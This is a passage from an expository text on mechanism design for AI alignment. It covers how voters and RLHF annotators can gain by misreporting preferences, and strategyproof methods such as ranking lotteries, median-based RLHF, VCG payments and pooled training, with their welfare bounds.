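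Suppose three people vote on three options, and the option with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities for the three options add up to 1. A voter can gain by lying only if the other two split their votes between her second and third choices. If she then votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins. She therefore lies if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for one-third of all possible utilities.

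Now suppose she also receives whatever she votes for, with c = 1. Lying helps her only if twice the utility of her second choice is more than the utility of her first choice plus 1/3, which is true for one-ninth of all possible utilities. For example, a voter with utilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 would lie in an ordinary vote, but here honesty gives her 0.88, compared with 0.80 for lying.

The two papers describe the 1/9 differently. The December paper describes it as the share of utilities for which lying is still beneficial when votes have consequences. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues described it as the share for which lying is beneficial in an ordinary vote but not in one with consequences. The calculation above supports the December description. The share described in July should be 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9.

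### Learning whole rankings

Honesty doesn't solve the earlier problem that demonstrations show only people's favourites, and so never plan Z. Fickinger and colleagues therefore describe a method that gets people to reveal their full rankings of M options:

1. In each of M rounds, every person picks an option. The robot carries it out only if that person hasn't picked it before. People prefer to get their rewards sooner, so they start with their favourite and work down.
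2. An option gets 1/t points from each person who first picks it in round t.
3. After each round, there is a small chance that the robot stops and chooses an option completely at random. The chance is 1 − 2^(−1/M), which adds up to one half over all the rounds.
4. If it never stops early, it chooses an option with probability proportional to its points.

The last step is equivalent to picking a person at random and giving them their first choice with the highest probability, their second with half that probability, and so on. Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows such lotteries, and nobody gains by misstating their ranking.

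In the main example, X and Y get 4/3 points each and Z gets 1. Including the random stops, the robot chooses Z 30% of the time, and the expected sum is 10.6. This is better than the 10 from a coin toss between X and Y, but worse than the 12 from always choosing Z.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the method's distortion, its worst-case loss of welfare, is of order √(M log M) for M options, regardless of the number of people. For 100 options, that is about 21, apart from a constant factor. They assume that everyone's utilities add up to the same total, so the bound doesn't cover cases where one person has much more at stake than the rest.

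### Strategic annotators

Developers of language models face the same problem when annotators care how the model will behave. As An and Du point out, annotators can have reasons to misreport when training ranks responses by Borda scores. Suppose six annotators rank three responses A, B, C and four rank them B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so A gets the highest reward. If the four pretend to prefer C to A, A's win rate drops to 60% and B comes first.

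Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that methods designed for conflicting preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF and the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues, can also be manipulated. In one example, one annotator values only a response's first feature and another values only its second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while response b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The sum of the annotators' values is higher for response a. But if the first annotator claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, response a appears to have no value to her and the method picks response b. She prefers response b, so, like Bob, she gains by understating how much she values the compromise.

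A single liar can also reduce total welfare almost to zero. In the worst-case example, one annotator claims to care as strongly as the method allows about a feature that nobody really values. The example depends on the other annotators having such weak preferences that one preference reported at full strength outweighs them all. With three or more annotators, rescaling everyone's preferences to the same strength would prevent this particular lie from working.

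### The price of honesty

Making a method strategyproof can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, the worst-case welfare of any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of the best achievable. For methods that don't use chance, this follows from Gibbard's 1973 theorem, which implies that such a method either lets one annotator decide everything or chooses from at most two fixed responses. Suppose one annotator decides, and her favourite response is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while her second choice is worth almost 1 to everyone. She picks her favourite, for a total welfare of about 1 when almost k was possible. A method limited to two fixed responses can do even worse, since both may be useless.

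The paper's proof for methods that use chance is less convincing. It treats every such method as a lottery over dictators and fixed pairs of responses, but Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows others. For example, a method could pick an annotator at random and then toss a coin between that annotator's top two responses, and nobody would gain by lying. In the case the proof uses, where everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice, this method achieves about half the best welfare however many annotators there are. Welfare can still fall short of the best by a factor of k if one annotator cares far more than the rest, because a lottery that treats everyone alike picks that person's favourite at most about one time in k.

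Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method leaves annotators a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and plans cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. If three people ask for 18, 20 and 25 degrees, the median is 20 and the average is 21. If the third person asks for 40 instead, the median stays at 20 but the average rises to 26.

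With k annotators, d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), if the comparisons cover all the policies the system might choose. The loss of welfare is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). A developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term from growing.

These guarantees require that the system can set each feature independently. A shared assistant can't do this, because time spent on Alice's work is taken from Bob's. The welfare bound also assumes the median is close to the average when there are many annotators, which isn't true if preferences are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, including the information is worth 1.2 to users on average, but the median is −1, however many people the company asks.

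Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays the amount that others lose because of their influence. Suppose the assistant maximises the sum of rewards, measured in money. Without Bob, Alice would get 10 from X. With him, she gets 6 from Z, so he pays 4 and is left with 2. If he lies to get Y, he pays 10 and is left with nothing. The survey also mentions older methods, such as Bayesian truth serum, that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

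### When only the direction counts

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof under some conditions. They consider a model that chooses randomly between two responses, with probabilities that reflect the annotators' choices.

If annotators make mistakes, they always gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer different responses, and each picks their favourite 73% of the time. The model then gives each response half the time. If Bob starts always picking his favourite, the model gives that response 63% of the time. Once everyone always picks their favourite, nobody can exaggerate any further. Each person then does as well as they would if a randomly chosen annotator decided each question, and nobody gains by lying.

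This doesn't contradict the Borda example. The four annotators who pretended to prefer C to A gained because the system always gave the response with the highest reward. If it sometimes had to choose between A and C, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, their lie would sometimes get them C instead of A.

Like the Borda rule, the method ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss, measured against a model that chooses at random, has no limit. They also calculated the loss using people's judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The loss was limited in all four datasets, and smaller where larger majorities agreed. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which factors mattered but differed on how much. These loss figures don't measure how often real annotators lie.

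### Fixed weights and reward posteriors

Fixed weights remove one reason to mislead an assistant, because Alice can't gain influence by repeating what she wants. But Bob's lie about Z still worked under fixed weights, because the assistant relied on him to learn his rewards. Fixed weights remove the incentive to lie only if the rewards are also fixed in advance, for example by a contract that says how much each kind of job counts. Similarly, Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that when a randomly chosen annotator decides, nobody gains by lying as long as the designer sets each annotator's chance of being chosen before seeing any reports.

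Treating the rewards as fixed means giving up what the assistant could have learned about them. In the off-switch example where Y was worth either 14 or 8 to Bob, the assistant did better by not letting him decide, because he prefers Y in both cases. For the same reason, he would always say 14 if asked. Honest answers would have raised the average sum from 12 to 13.

When Y was worth either 16 or 4, Bob always preferred the option with the higher sum, so he would have no reason to lie. A designer can therefore let the assistant take Bob's word in cases where a lie wouldn't help him. Where a lie would help, the assistant can rely on the contract or on evidence he can't easily fake, such as a deadline set by his employer.
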